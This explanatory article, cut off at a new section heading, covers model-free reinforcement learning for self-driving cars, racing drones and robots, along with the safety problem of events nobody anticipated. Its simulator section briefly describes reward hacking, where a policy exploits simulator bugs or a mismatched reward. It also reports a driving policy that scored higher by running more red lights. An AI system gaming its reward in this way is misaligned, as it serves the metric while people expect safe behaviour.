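# Model-free reinforcement learning in open-world driving and robotics, and the safety problem of unanticipated events

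## Reinforcement learning, models and open worlds

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a high total numerical reward. Engineers use it to train controllers for legged robots, robot arms, drones and road vehicles. In its model-free form, the program learns from the rewards it has received, without equations or any other way to predict how the world will respond. This makes it attractive for city driving, because nobody can write down equations that predict how a crowd at a crossing will move. Model-free learning also raises a safety problem, because people and objects on the street do things that engineers did not anticipate, and a vehicle's makers have to decide whether it is safe before they have seen those things happen.

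### A car approaching a junction

A driverless car is approaching a junction forty metres ahead, and a cyclist is hidden behind a parked van. The state is the complete description of this situation, including the grip of the road surface and the position and speed of the car and every other road user, including the cyclist. The observation is the part of the state that the cameras and radar detect, which excludes the cyclist. Perhaps ten times a second, the controller picks an action, such as a braking force and a steering angle. After each action it receives a reward, a single number from a formula that the engineers wrote. The formula might add a little for each metre of progress, subtract a little for harsh braking and subtract a lot for a collision.

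The policy is the function, usually a neural network, that turns what the system observes into an action. A policy that maximised only the next reward would enter the junction too fast, because the reward for progress is immediate and the penalty for a collision comes later. Learning therefore aims to maximise the return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with distant rewards counting for less. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k, where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With ten decisions a second and γ at 0.99, a collision ten seconds away still counts for about 37 per cent of its full penalty. With γ at 0.9, it counts for less than a hundredth of one per cent, so it has almost no influence on the action the policy learns to take at that point.

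A value function gives the average return to expect from a state s, written V(s), or from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on, written Q(s, a). Q is more useful for control because it lets the controller compare actions, such as braking now or holding its speed. A controller with an accurate Q for the best possible policy only needs to pick the action with the highest value, without looking further ahead.

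The standard mathematical frame for all this is the Markov decision process, which Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a university textbook, write as a list of five things:

- the set of possible states
- the set of possible actions
- the transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), meaning the chance that state s′ follows when the controller takes action a in state s
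- the reward function R(s, a)
- the discount factor γ

A state is "Markov" if, given that state and the current action, the earlier history makes no difference to what comes next. A single camera image fails this condition because it shows where a cyclist is but not how fast she is moving. Designers commonly address this by giving the network several consecutive images or some form of memory.

### Learning with and without a model

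In reinforcement learning, a model is an estimate of the world's transition probabilities that predicts which state and reward will follow a given action. Model-based methods learn a model or receive one from their designers, then use it to choose actions or train a policy. Model-free methods do not use one. According to Hester and Stone, computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, model-free methods update the value function directly from experience, while model-based methods update it by planning with the learned model.

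Model-free methods can need much less memory. Suppose an engineer divides the junction coarsely into 1,000 states, with five possible actions. A table of Q values then has 5,000 entries, while a table of transition probabilities needs five million, one for each combination of state, action and next state. More generally, memory grows with the square of the number of states for model-based methods but only linearly for model-free ones, as Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*.

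Both approaches start from one equation. Under the best possible policy, the value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over all the next states that could follow:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × the average, weighted by p(s′ | s, a), of the highest Q(s′, a′)

Anyone who wants to compute the right-hand side needs p, and p amounts to a list of everything that can happen next with a probability beside each item. Q-learning, one of the best-known model-free algorithms, gets by without the list. It puts the one next state that did occur in place of the average, and moves the old value a small part of the way towards the result:

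new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × highest Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward received and α, the step size, sets how far each experience shifts the estimate.

Suppose the table holds a value of 4 for braking gently at forty metres. The car brakes gently, receives a reward of 1, and is now at thirty-six metres, where the best action in the table has a value of 5. With a discount factor of 0.9, this experience gives a new estimate of 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, which is 1.5 above the old value. With a step size of 0.1, the value in the table rises by 0.15, to 4.15.

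That calculation used the state the car reached after braking, without predicting it beforehand. A model-based learner could estimate the value of braking before the car braked. If its predictor gave an 80 per cent chance of a next state worth 5 and a 20 per cent chance of one worth −10, the estimate would be 1 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10) = 2.8. Q-learning gets near the same figure only after many attempts, about a fifth of which lead to the bad outcome. Neither method protects against unanticipated outcomes, because an outcome missing from the predictor's list gets a probability of zero, and one that never occurred in training does not affect the Q value.

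"Model-free" describes only the learner. Trial and error with a real car at a real junction would be intolerable, so engineers usually train the learner in a simulator, a program that computes how cyclists, tyres and other cars behave. Someone has to write this model of the world or fit it to recorded data, even though the learner never uses it to make predictions.

### Open worlds and unanticipated events

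On a traditional factory line, engineers can largely avoid this difficulty by controlling the surroundings. Gammelli and colleagues describe the classical production line as designed to exclude surprises, with people standing by for the rare exception. They contrast it with self-driving cars and delivery robots, which meet situations and combinations of tasks that nobody can fully list in advance. Unlike the factory line, which is close to a closed world, the street is an open world, where new kinds of object, behaviour and condition keep appearing. For example, shared electric scooters spread through American cities from 2017 onwards, and someone writing a driving simulator in 2014 had no reason to include them.

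Some definitions instead make openness depend on what the machine models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safe Behavior in Open Worlds*, an undated abstract of a research project, defines an open world as one in which the AI agent does not model most aspects of its environment. Taken literally, this would make every world open to a model-free controller, which does not model its environment. For safety, it is more useful to ask which parts of the environment the system's builders had described.

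Developers describe the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions they built the system for. A company might confine its cars to mapped streets, in daylight, below 50 kilometres an hour. These limits exclude motorways, but the environment is still open, because the limits cover only conditions that somebody thought to name, and many unexpected things can happen on a mapped street in daylight.

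Engineers describe some events inside the domain more fully than others before the car encounters them. For example, they have both described an oncoming car turning across the junction and trained the policy on it. The simulator contained thousands of such turns, the reward penalised collisions, and testers checked the result.

A known unknown is a possibility that someone has described but whose timing, size or probability remains uncertain. For example, driving engineers know that a child may run out from behind a parked van, but they don't know how often this will happen on a particular street or how fast the child will be running. Training may have included few or no examples of it, but engineers can use the description to script a simulation, set a penalty or write a test.

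An unanticipated event is one of a kind that nobody described in the simulator, the reward, the safety rules or the tests. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, mention traffic lights being carried in the back of a trailer. A human driver behind the trailer would see that the lights are cargo, but a team that had never thought of such a load would have designed the car only for signals fixed at junctions. Any engineer who reads about the trailer can add it to the simulator, which makes it a known unknown. Whether an event is unanticipated therefore depends on the team and the date, and nobody can list the events that are unanticipated now.

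It also depends on how general the descriptions are, which accounts for much of the disagreement about this subject. A rule to slow down for any solid object in the lane covers a sofa, even though nobody on the team thought of sofas. People who expect broad training and general responses to deal with most surprises can point to many such cases. But the same rule does not help with the trailer, because the lane ahead may be clear and the mistake would be to obey the lights.

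An unanticipated event also differs from an out-of-distribution one, which is unlike the policy's training data. Lehman and colleagues doubted that a driving policy trained only in the United States would work if a company moved it straight to Britain. British roads would be out-of-distribution for that policy but not unanticipated, because the rules of British driving are published and an engineer could describe the change in a sentence. In the trailer example, by contrast, trailers and traffic lights are both common in driving data, and only the combination is strange.

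Zhu and colleagues model the undescribed state mathematically. In their setting, the value functions cover only the states the agent is aware of, and an action chosen with those values can lead to a state that has none. They give the new state the average value of the known ones and continue learning. They prove that the total reward lost, compared with the best possible policy, then grows more slowly than the number of attempts. This result applies to learning over many attempts that each begin from the same starting point, whereas a car cannot start again after hitting someone. The proof also assumes that unknown states are, with high probability, worth no more than the average known state, so the value assigned to them tends to be too high. Overestimating unknown states helps exploration but is the wrong bias for a car in traffic.

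In 1921 the economist Frank Knight drew a related distinction between "risk", which people can measure, and "uncertainty", which they cannot. A fleet operator with long records of tyre failures faces risk. The operator faces uncertainty where no record or calculation yields a probability, which is true of every unanticipated event and some anticipated ones. Lehman and colleagues quote Milton Friedman's standard objection that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to "every conceivable event". A team can assign two per cent to "something we have not thought of", and that number may help an insurer. But an engineer cannot simulate an unspecified event or use the number to decide whether the car should brake or keep going.

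### Safety and assurance

A system can be safe without anyone having grounds to claim so in advance. Suppose two companies release cars with identical hardware and the same policy on the same streets. One company tested its car for years and kept the results, while the other did no testing. The cars are equally safe, but only the first company has grounds to say so. Assurance means both these grounds and the work of producing them, and it is what unanticipated events threaten most directly.

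Unanticipated events need not make a car unsafe. Lehman and colleagues are generally pessimistic about reinforcement learning in open worlds, but they accept that some ways of acting hold up better than others when the unexpected happens. Their example is an aeroplane that carries more fuel than the trip requires, which helps in many emergencies that nobody had to foresee individually. Driving slowly at junctions and keeping a long following distance help a car in a similar way. A policy with such habits might get through decades of surprises without hurting anyone.

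The company and whoever licenses it have to decide before those decades have passed. Engineers can show the results of ten thousand simulated turns by an oncoming car across the junction. For the child behind the van, they can vary the child's running speed and timing and report when the car fails to stop. They have no simulation results for an event that nobody described. They can only claim that the policy's good behaviour carries over to kinds of situation nobody listed, and all their evidence for this comes from listed situations.

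A model-free policy makes the claim harder to check in one respect. If a planner has an explicit, readable model, an engineer can go through the outcomes it considers and look for what is missing. This is much harder with large neural predictors, which encode those outcomes in millions of weights. The value 4.15 for braking gently at forty metres is an average over what happened in training, with no record of the individual events. To find out what the training left out, engineers have to go back to the simulator and the training logs, or watch how the car behaves.

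## How a policy is trained without a model, and why this suits driving and robotics

Steering angles and braking forces vary continuously, so a table of Q values is awkward to use. Engineers in driving and robotics therefore often train the policy itself. They run it, see which actions led to more reward than expected, and adjust the network's weights to make those actions more likely. A standard algorithm for this is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017).

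### Proximal policy optimisation, step by step

During training, a policy gives each possible action a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities, so that it can learn by trial and error. Forty metres from a junction, for example, a driving policy might brake gently one time in five and hold its speed otherwise.

Training starts by collecting experience. Many copies of the simulator run in parallel under the current policy for a fixed number of steps. The program records each observation, the action taken, the probability the policy gave that action and the reward that followed. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving simulator built at the company Applied Intuition that handles 1.3 million decisions a second on one graphics processor. If each simulated driver decides ten times a second, a second of computing yields about 36 hours of driving.

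The program then estimates the advantage of each recorded action, meaning how much better it turned out than the policy's average behaviour in that state. For this it trains a second network to estimate the value function V(s). The one-step estimate is

δ = r + γ × V(s′) − V(s)

With the same figures as in the Q-learning example, δ is again 1.5, so braking gently went better than expected. A single δ can miss the harm of braking late, which may look fine until the car reaches the junction. PPO therefore usually adds the δ values of later steps, multiplying the one k steps ahead by (γλ)^k. Raising λ, which lies between 0 and 1, gives more weight to the rewards the simulator produced and less to the value network's estimates.

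The third step changes the policy. For each recorded action, the program computes the probability ratio ρ, which is the action's probability under the changed policy divided by its probability when the data were collected. Multiplying ρ by the advantage A gives a score, and raising the total score makes good actions more likely and bad ones less likely. Left unchecked, this goes too far, because the advantages describe what happened under the old policy and become unreliable as the new one moves away from it. PPO replaces the product with

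min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where "clip" means that a ratio outside the stated limits counts as the nearest limit. Suppose the probability of braking gently has risen from 0.2 to 0.3, a ratio of 1.5, and the advantage is 2. The plain product is 3.0. With ε at 0.2 the ratio counts as only 1.2, so the term is 2.4. Raising the probability to 0.4 would still give 2.4, and the program gains nothing by pushing this action further. If the advantage were −2, the two products would be −3.0 and −2.4, and the minimum keeps the full −3.0. The formula thus limits the credit for a change that looks good and leaves the penalty for one that looks bad.

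The program makes several passes over the data in this way, discards it, and collects more with the new policy. Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average score was 0.82 with ε at 0.2, but −0.39 with no limit on the change, because training on one task, a running robot, left the policy far worse than random. The clip protects only the training process, since a small change in probabilities can still make a dangerous action more likely.

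The same clipped formula is still in use. In *TerraTransfer*, also from Applied Intuition, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) used it to train a driving policy for 96 hours on 16 graphics processors, over 2.4 billion simulated kilometres.

### Learning on the robot itself

Discarding data is practical only where new data can be collected quickly. A real robot arm that makes ten decisions a second produces 36,000 records in an hour, while the *TerraZero* simulator produces as many in about three hundredths of a second. Engineers training on hardware therefore tend to prefer off-policy methods, which can reuse experience gathered under earlier versions of the policy.

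Q-learning has this property because its update works the same way whichever policy chose the action. Off-policy actor-critic methods use two networks to extend the idea to continuous actions. The critic learns Q(s, a) from random samples of a record of everything the robot has done. The actor, which is the policy, shifts towards the actions the critic rates highest. Soft actor-critic, from 2018, is a widely used version.

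Reusing past data requires the critic to extrapolate to actions the robot never tried. Because the actor is trained to choose the actions with the highest ratings, it will end up choosing some that the critic has overestimated. A common remedy is to train two critics and use the lower rating.

Learning on hardware could also let a robot adjust as its motors wear or its load changes, but few flying robots do this. According to *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026), engineers typically train controllers for quadrotors (drones with four rotors) before use and then leave them fixed, which limits how far the controllers can adapt.

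### Doing without equations for people and contact

A short calculation shows why the learner needs no model. The probability of a whole drive is a product of two kinds of factor: the policy's probability for each action, and the world's probability for each next state. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. When the program asks how that sum changes as it adjusts the policy's weights, the world's terms drop out, because p(s′ | s, a) does not contain those weights. What remains is the policy gradient, the direction in which to move the weights:

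average over drives of [ sum over steps of ∇ log π(a | s) × return ]

Here π(a | s) is the policy's probability for the action, and ∇ is the rate of change with respect to the weights. PPO uses the advantage instead of the return, which makes the estimate less noisy. The program can compute all of this from recorded drives.

Training without a model helps with crowds and physical contact. When a robot's foot strikes the ground, the forces on its leg change abruptly, and planning methods that rely on smooth equations struggle with such jumps. The policy gradient requires only running the contact and recording the outcome. More generally, Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) write in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* that model-free deep learning can find high-reward policies for unknown systems and arbitrary reward functions.

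Training still requires other road users. Recent driving projects supply them through self-play, in which copies of the policy control many or all of the vehicles. Xiong and colleagues gave every simulated driver the same network but drew each driver's reward weights at random for each episode, so that some were rewarded more for speed and others for comfort or keeping to the lane. This meant they didn't have to specify how human drivers behave, but it assumes that other people on the road pursue some mixture of the rewards used in training. That assumption covers an impatient driver well, but not a driver who stops in the lane to photograph a rainbow.

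### Optimising the task itself

Another argument for model-free learning concerns what the controller tries to achieve, and its clearest test came from drone racing. A racing drone must fly through a series of gates as fast as possible. In conventional optimal control, a planner uses equations of the drone's motion to compute a fast path, and a controller then follows that path by repeatedly solving a small optimisation problem during the flight.

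Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, compared a policy trained by PPO with two such controllers. Trajectory tracking follows a path with a fixed time for each point, while contouring control follows a path but sets its own speed. All three used the same simple drone model for design or training. The researchers tested them on that model with some of its physical properties varied, on a more realistic simulated model, and on a real drone. The table gives the share of successful runs, with the average lap time where there was one.

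| Drone in the test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 44% (4.92 s) | 76% (5.03 s) | 100% (5.14 s) |
| Realistic model | 0% | 20% (5.34 s) | 100% (5.26 s) |
| Real drone | 0% | 50% (5.54 s) | 85% (5.35 s) |

Experiments by Song and colleagues ruled out better optimisation as the explanation for reinforcement learning's advantage. A policy they trained to follow the planned path did so less closely than the conventional controller. They then trained two policies with the same algorithm, rewarding one for following the path and the other for progress towards the next gate. Only the gate-progress policy coped with the realistic drone. Once the drone falls behind, the planned path is out of date, and a controller that keeps following it may clip a gate. A policy rewarded for progress can instead take any line that works from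 the drone's current position.

The researchers trained the policy on a proxy for lap time, the true objective, because lap time is available only once per lap and gives the learner little feedback. At each step, they rewarded the reduction in distance to the next gate, minus a small penalty for fast rotation. They also subtracted 10 points for a crash and added 10 for finishing. This proxy is closer to the true objective than following a path is.

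The reliability figures also depend on how fast the drone must fly. Song and colleagues report that earlier researchers flew a real drone using trajectory tracking at reduced thrust, with a 100 per cent success rate and a lap time of 6.12 seconds. With some power in reserve, this conventional controller was slower than the learned policy but more dependable, a better trade-off for most uses outside racing.

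Later work has narrowed the claim for model-free learning by showing that the gate-progress objective, which made the difference in 2023, does not require it. In *Rethinking Reference Trajectories in Agile Drone Racing*, Zhao, Guan and Li (2025) used this objective in a model-based controller. At each moment, the controller simulates thousands of random variations on its current plan and averages them, giving the better ones more weight. On a small circular track, their real drone took 6.56 seconds against a computed optimum of 6.33. They did not race it against a learned policy, and a conventional contouring controller was faster, at 5.84 seconds, though it passed through the gates less accurately.

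*Leveling the Playing Field* (2025) examined how researchers make such comparisons. It found that when learned and classical controllers received equal treatment on a quadrotor with a fixed arm, the gap between them was much smaller than earlier papers had claimed. The learned controller was better at fast manoeuvres, and the classical one settled more accurately on its target.

Learned policies have kept winning drone races. The policy from 2023 beat three champion pilots using 36 motion-capture cameras that tracked the drone's position. The drone in *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) instead relied on one onboard camera and motion sensors, and in April 2025 it beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi. It came third in a race with four autonomous drones at the same event because it could not avoid other drones, although it was more than twice as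 fast as the slowest. The open problems listed in *On Your Own* (2025) include safety, races that mix humans and robots, and the transfer of policies from simulation to reality.

### Meeting one's own errors

The main alternative to reinforcement learning for training a driving policy is imitation, in which engineers record human drivers and train a network to reproduce what they did. Imitation also needs no model of the world, and the recordings contain real people in real traffic. But if the network steers slightly too far left and the car ends up half a metre off its line, it is in a position human drivers seldom reach. The recordings therefore contain few examples of what to do next, and the network's next action is likely to be worse.

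Such errors compound. A network that errs on one step in a thousand and recovers at once from every error makes 0.1 errors on average in a run of 100 steps, or ten seconds. If each error instead leads to unfamiliar situations where the network keeps erring until the run ends, the average is about 5. The first average grows in proportion to the length of the run, and the second grows roughly with its square. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, argue that collecting more recordings does not by itself remove the problem.

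A policy trained in a simulator drifts off course thousands of times, observes the results and receives more reward when it recovers. Self-play also exposes it to other agents' errors. Xiong and colleagues point out that self-play produces many collisions, near-misses and recoveries, which are rare in driving logs.

This argument supports practice in a closed loop, where the learner's own actions determine what it faces next. Reinforcement learning provides this but can need billions of steps, and Rowe and colleagues' policy drove from camera images through a large, slow network, so they trained most of their system another way. They first used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a small teacher policy that received the positions of all objects as numbers. The large network then drove in simulation and learned to imitate the correct manoeuvre, which the teacher supplied for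 every situation the network got into, including those caused by its own mistakes. This technique is called DAgger, for "dataset aggregation".

### One pass through a network

After training, a policy chooses each action in a single pass through its network. The *MonoRace* policy has three hidden layers of 64 units and runs 500 times a second on the drone's small flight controller. Zhao and colleagues' planner needed 6.7 milliseconds per decision on a more powerful onboard computer. They had to cut the variations it tried from 8,192 to 2,048 to fly at 50 decisions a second.

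This difference in speed matters a great deal for a racing drone. It matters less for a car that decides ten times a second, because 100 milliseconds per decision leaves time for a good deal of planning. The policy saves time by skipping the step in which a planner predicts what an action will lead to, so nothing inside it can detect a bad outcome in time to prevent the action.

### Domain randomisation

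A policy trained in one simulated world learns the quirks of that world. To prevent this, engineers vary the simulator's settings ξ between episodes, a practice called domain randomisation. They draw ξ from ranges they have chosen and train the policy to maximise the average return over all the draws.

A car travelling at speed v on a road with friction coefficient μ has a braking distance of about v² / (2μg), where g is the acceleration of gravity. At 36 kilometres an hour, that is 5.7 metres on dry asphalt with μ at 0.9, and 12.7 metres on a wet surface with μ at 0.4. Suppose the engineers draw μ from between these two values and the policy cannot observe it. To avoid every collision, the policy must always brake about 13 metres out, which is unnecessarily early on most days. Since training maximises average reward, the policy may brake a little later and collide in a few of the slipperiest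 cases, unless the penalty for collisions is large. A policy with memory can do better by using the car's response to a first touch of the brakes. On ice, with μ at 0.1, the car needs 51 metres, but training gave the policy no reason to brake that early.

The engineers choose which quantities to randomise and over what ranges. Song and colleagues first measured their drone, including the delay between command and response, and then randomised what they could not measure well, such as air drag and the thrust each command produces. Bahnam and colleagues varied about thirty physical quantities, in most of their networks by 40 or 50 per cent around the measured value. They gave their fastest network narrower ranges for several quantities and different rewards. In driving, Wu and colleagues vary the size of vehicles, how they accelerate and turn, and what their drivers are rewarded for.

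A policy that can observe a randomised quantity learns a different response for each value. Xiong and colleagues include each simulated driver's reward weights in its observations, so one network can drive cautiously or assertively on request. If the quantity is hidden, the policy learns behaviour that works tolerably across the range.

A policy can sometimes cope with conditions outside the range used to test it in simulation. For the *MonoRace* drone, that range was 30 per cent either side of the nominal model. During its fastest lap, the measured forces and motor speeds at times differed from the model by more than this, and the drone stayed stable. This is good evidence that broad training covers surprises, at least where the surprise is an unusual value of a familiar quantity. A drone that can handle 40 per cent less thrust can do so whether the cause is an old battery or a damaged propeller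 that nobody thought of.

### The simulator as a hidden model

The transition probabilities drop out of the policy gradient, but the simulator still implements them when it produces each outcome the learner sees. People chose the simulator's rules, and in *TerraZero* their choices are reasonable. Pedestrians move under one simple set of equations, cars and cyclists under another, and trucks under a third that includes the sideways forces on tyres. The simulator registers a collision when two rectangles overlap.

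Rowe and colleagues' simulator is even simpler. It represents road users and obstacles as boxes, the map as lines, and the states of traffic lights as small spheres. They argue that this is enough to learn robust driving, and they may well be right for most of what happens on a street. But the simulator has no obvious way to represent a set of traffic lights lying in the back of a trailer, so a policy would not encounter one even in years of simulated practice.

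Simulator developers know that their lists are incomplete and keep extending them. Wu and colleagues criticise an earlier self-play simulator, Gigaflow, for leaving out construction zones, clusters of crashed vehicles and jaywalking pedestrians, and they add all three. Their best reply to the objection that the list is still incomplete is that its items combine freely. A jaywalker may step out beside a crash at a junction with an unusual signal pattern, although nobody wrote that scene. Random combination covers many such situations, but engineers still have to describe every item, and the rules for how the items behave stay the same in every combination.

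Omissions from a simulator can distort safety figures the most. Bahnam and colleagues flew each of their drone-control networks 100 times in a randomised simulation and compared the results with real flights. The simulated lap times closely matched the real ones, but the simulated crash rates were less accurate. Some real crashes came from errors in estimating the drone's position from camera images, and the simulator did not model these errors accurately.

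A learner can also exploit a simulator's faults. Huck and colleagues trace reward hacking to two causes, which are simplifications and bugs in the simulator and a reward that differs from what its designers meant. For example, a simulator that represents cars as rectangles may let them pass through a gap where real cars would scrape their mirrors. A policy that uses the gap earns more reward, so training will favour it.

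### The case for predicting ahead

If a model is present anyway, one might prefer to let the controller use it. Researchers often call a model learned from data a world model. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three uses for one. A planner can consult it while the robot is acting, a policy can train on the experience it generates, and engineers can use it to test a policy that someone else has trained.

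The oldest argument for using a world model is data efficiency. A robot that has spent an hour moving blocks has 36,000 records of what happened after each action. A model-free learner uses these records to improve its estimates of reward. A world model can learn from the same records how blocks move and generate any number of imagined attempts. Wang and colleagues credit such models with reducing the data needed for continuous control, and cite the DayDreamer project, which trained physical robots this way.

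Planning also lets a controller respond to situations it has not practised. If a world model correctly predicts that a mattress sliding off a roof rack will land in the lane, a planner can compare braking with changing lanes, even though no training episode rewarded either in that setting. Zhao and colleagues make a milder claim about racing, that learned policies tend to fit the track they trained on, while a planner can handle a new one. An engineer or another program can also inspect the plan's predicted paths for the car and a cyclist, and reject the plan before the car moves.

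All this depends on the world model's predictions, which are least reliable in unfamiliar states, where the model has little training data and must extrapolate. Its errors also accumulate, because each predicted state becomes the starting point for the next prediction. If its estimate of a cyclist's speed is off by one metre per second, its prediction of her position will be off by half a metre after half a second and by four metres after four seconds.

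Planning makes this worse, because a planner picks the plan with the best predicted outcome, and that prediction is often one of the most mistaken. Suppose 1,000 candidate plans are equally good and the model's errors in valuing them are independent, with a standard deviation of 1. The chosen plan will look about 3.2 units better than it is. Model-free learning has a similar problem when an actor is trained towards its critic's overestimates. Wang and colleagues add that a handwritten physics simulator may come with stated conditions under which its equations hold, while the limits of a learned model depend on its data and on how well it generalises, which are harder to write down.

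A plan can also be hard to check. Many world models predict in a compressed internal code, and Wang and colleagues warn that the compression can drop or blur a hazard. They describe a robot that approaches a partly hidden obstacle and loses track of where it is. The model then predicts a clear path and the planner chooses it, so an engineer who inspected the plan would not see the hazard either.

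## Results in simulated driving, real vehicles and robots

Most evidence about model-free driving comes from simulators, and much less has been published about its use on public roads. Engineers have tested learned policies on physical robots for years, but usually in places where a failure would damage little besides the robot.

### Self-play at scale

Many later driving projects build on Gigaflow, a simulator from researchers at Apple. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used it in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* to train a single policy over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, without any recordings of human drivers. On one machine with eight graphics processors, Gigaflow generates 42 years of driving experience per hour.

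The policy matched or beat the best earlier results on three independent driving benchmarks. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* reports that in a separate endurance test the policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) gives the distance as more than 3 million kilometres between collisions or departures from the road. The two figures imply an average speed of about 20 kilometres an hour, which is plausible for a city. If the average speed was the same in training, the 1.6 billion kilometres driven there came to roughly 9,000 years of driving, or nine days of computing on a single machine.

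In the endurance test, the other drivers were copies of the same policy. A policy that relies on other drivers to brake at the last moment can be very safe among its copies but dangerous among people. *SPACeR* (2025) lists divergence from human behaviour among the main obstacles to using self-play policies on real roads, because a policy that maximises reward may act unpredictably and fail to coordinate with human drivers.

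Some of the benchmarks use scenes recorded in real traffic, which partly addresses this objection. On scenes from the driverless-car company Waymo, Gigaflow's policy scored 99.16 on a composite measure designed by its developers, and the human drivers' recorded paths scored at most 99.07. However, the other cars in that test followed a simple rule for keeping their distance, so they were more predictable than people.

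Later projects have mostly extended the range of road users and maps. Gigaflow moved pedestrians with the same equations as cars, while *SHRED* (2026) trains vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists together and gives each type its own way of moving, rewards and goals. For *TerraZero*, Wu and colleagues trained a policy from scratch on maps of real cities, without human demonstrations. They claim it is the first fully learned policy to lead both the standard nuPlan test, which uses recorded city scenes, and InterPlan, a collection of rarer interactions.

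The *TerraZero* policies also drove on the left where the map required it, without being explicitly taught to. The simulator penalises driving against the direction of a lane, and the lanes on a British map point the other way, so a policy that has learned to follow lanes has already learned most of what driving on the left requires. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems against the worry about moving an American policy to Britain.

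### One learning car or many

Self-play takes extra computation because the network has to run for many cars in each scene. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, directly compares self-play with training a single car. Xiaomi's engineers used PPO to train a policy called DriveRL on 922,703 scenes from recorded drives. In the main version, only one car learns. In half the scenes, the surrounding traffic replays the recording, and in the other half, most of the other cars follow a simple distance-keeping rule. Training took about 21 hours on 96 graphics processors.

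DriveRL drove 15-second nuPlan scenes, each scored out of 100 for progress, safety, compliance and comfort. The single-car version averaged 93.01 over six test settings. With self-play, in which up to ten other cars ran the same policy during training, the best version averaged 93.11 and three others averaged between 92.2 and 92.4, so self-play gave no consistent gain.

Xiaomi's engineers attribute this result to the benchmark, in which the other cars follow either a recording or the simple rule, so skilled negotiation brings little benefit. That explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much self-play helps among real drivers. The engineers still chose self-play for the version they put on the road.

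DriveRL also scored higher than the human drivers' recorded paths in all six settings. Its lead was largest when the other cars reacted, because a recorded path cannot adjust to changes in traffic. When the other cars also followed their recorded paths, the lead fell to between half a point and four points.

The engineers raised the average to 93.57 by adding a search that runs while the car is driving. The program draws up to 64 candidate actions from the policy, simulates the next five steps for each, and overrides the policy's first choice only if another action looks clearly better. The simulation assumes that other road users keep their current acceleration and rate of turn. This assumption is a predictive model, so the best-scoring version is partly model-based, although its policy was trained without one.

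Neither the nuPlan score nor the reward used for DriveRL's main results counts red-light violations. When the engineers added a penalty for them in a separate experiment, violations fell from 3.88 to 2.03 per cent, counting only scenes in which the human driver had obeyed the light. All six nuPlan scores also fell, by 1.2 to 3.1 points, so the policy that ran more red lights scored higher.

### Driving from camera images

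All the policies described so far receive the positions of other road users as numbers, but a real car must estimate them from sensor data. Several projects in 2026 tried to close this gap, mostly by using such a policy to train a network that takes images as input, as Rowe and colleagues did.

For *TerraTransfer*, Xiong and colleagues trained an image network to reproduce their self-play policy's action probabilities on 1.83 million camera frames, about 51 hours of recording. They tested it in HUGSIM, a simulator that builds photorealistic scenes from real recordings. The image network scored 0.490, close to the 0.520 of the self-play policy, which had the exact positions. The strongest earlier system scored 0.452. The comparison is approximate because the researchers had to recalculate two parts of the score for a policy that chooses one action at a time instead of planning a path.

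The ranking changed in the hardest scenes, where surrounding cars may deliberately drive into the test car, sometimes passing through other vehicles on the way. Xiong and colleagues' policy scored 0.150 in these scenes, and the earlier system scored 0.255. They say their policy scored lower because it responded cautiously and often failed to finish the route.

Rowe and colleagues found the same pattern with a different network. Across all HUGSIM scenes, the network scored 38.5 out of 100 when trained by self-play and 35.7 when trained by imitation. In the hardest scenes, the self-play policy scored only 21.6, compared with 32.5 for the imitation policy. The imitation policy tended to drive fast, which happened to take it away from attackers. It also hit things harder, at an average of 5.27 metres per second compared with 1.95 for the self-play policy, or about seven times the energy for a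 car of the same weight. Ordinary traffic has nothing like a car that drives through another vehicle and then attacks. The self-play policy tended to slow down and give way, which limited the damage even where it lowered its score.

On the same full set of scenes, Xiaomi's camera network scored 46.6 after its engineers added 237,000 simulated scenes to its training data. A smaller experiment in *DriveZero* suggests that a reinforcement-learned teacher helps because it can drive routes that the recorded human driver did not take. On another benchmark, a network trained on the teacher's paths scored 93.61, slightly below the 93.92 it scored with human paths. It exceeded that score, reaching 94.41, only when the engineers also trained it on the teacher's paths to other destinations from the same starting scenes.

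A teacher that sees exact positions can also mislead its student. If it brakes for a cyclist hidden behind a van, the student has to imitate the braking without seeing a reason for it. *Pictura* (2026) avoids this by training directly on images with PPO, over 50 billion decisions and about 35 million kilometres. Its policy performed nearly as well as one trained on exact positions, and it beat such policies on road layouts from Waymo's recordings. The test images came from the Pictura simulator, so the results do not show that the policy can drive from real camera images.

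Rowe and colleagues compared the two approaches on a small network and found that learning from a teacher took about 3,000 times fewer steps. They acknowledge that their simplified scenes leave out debris, unusual obstacles, weather and lighting. Xiong and colleagues likewise note that a policy trained on boxes misses brake lights and hand signals.

### A reproduction on the map of a real city

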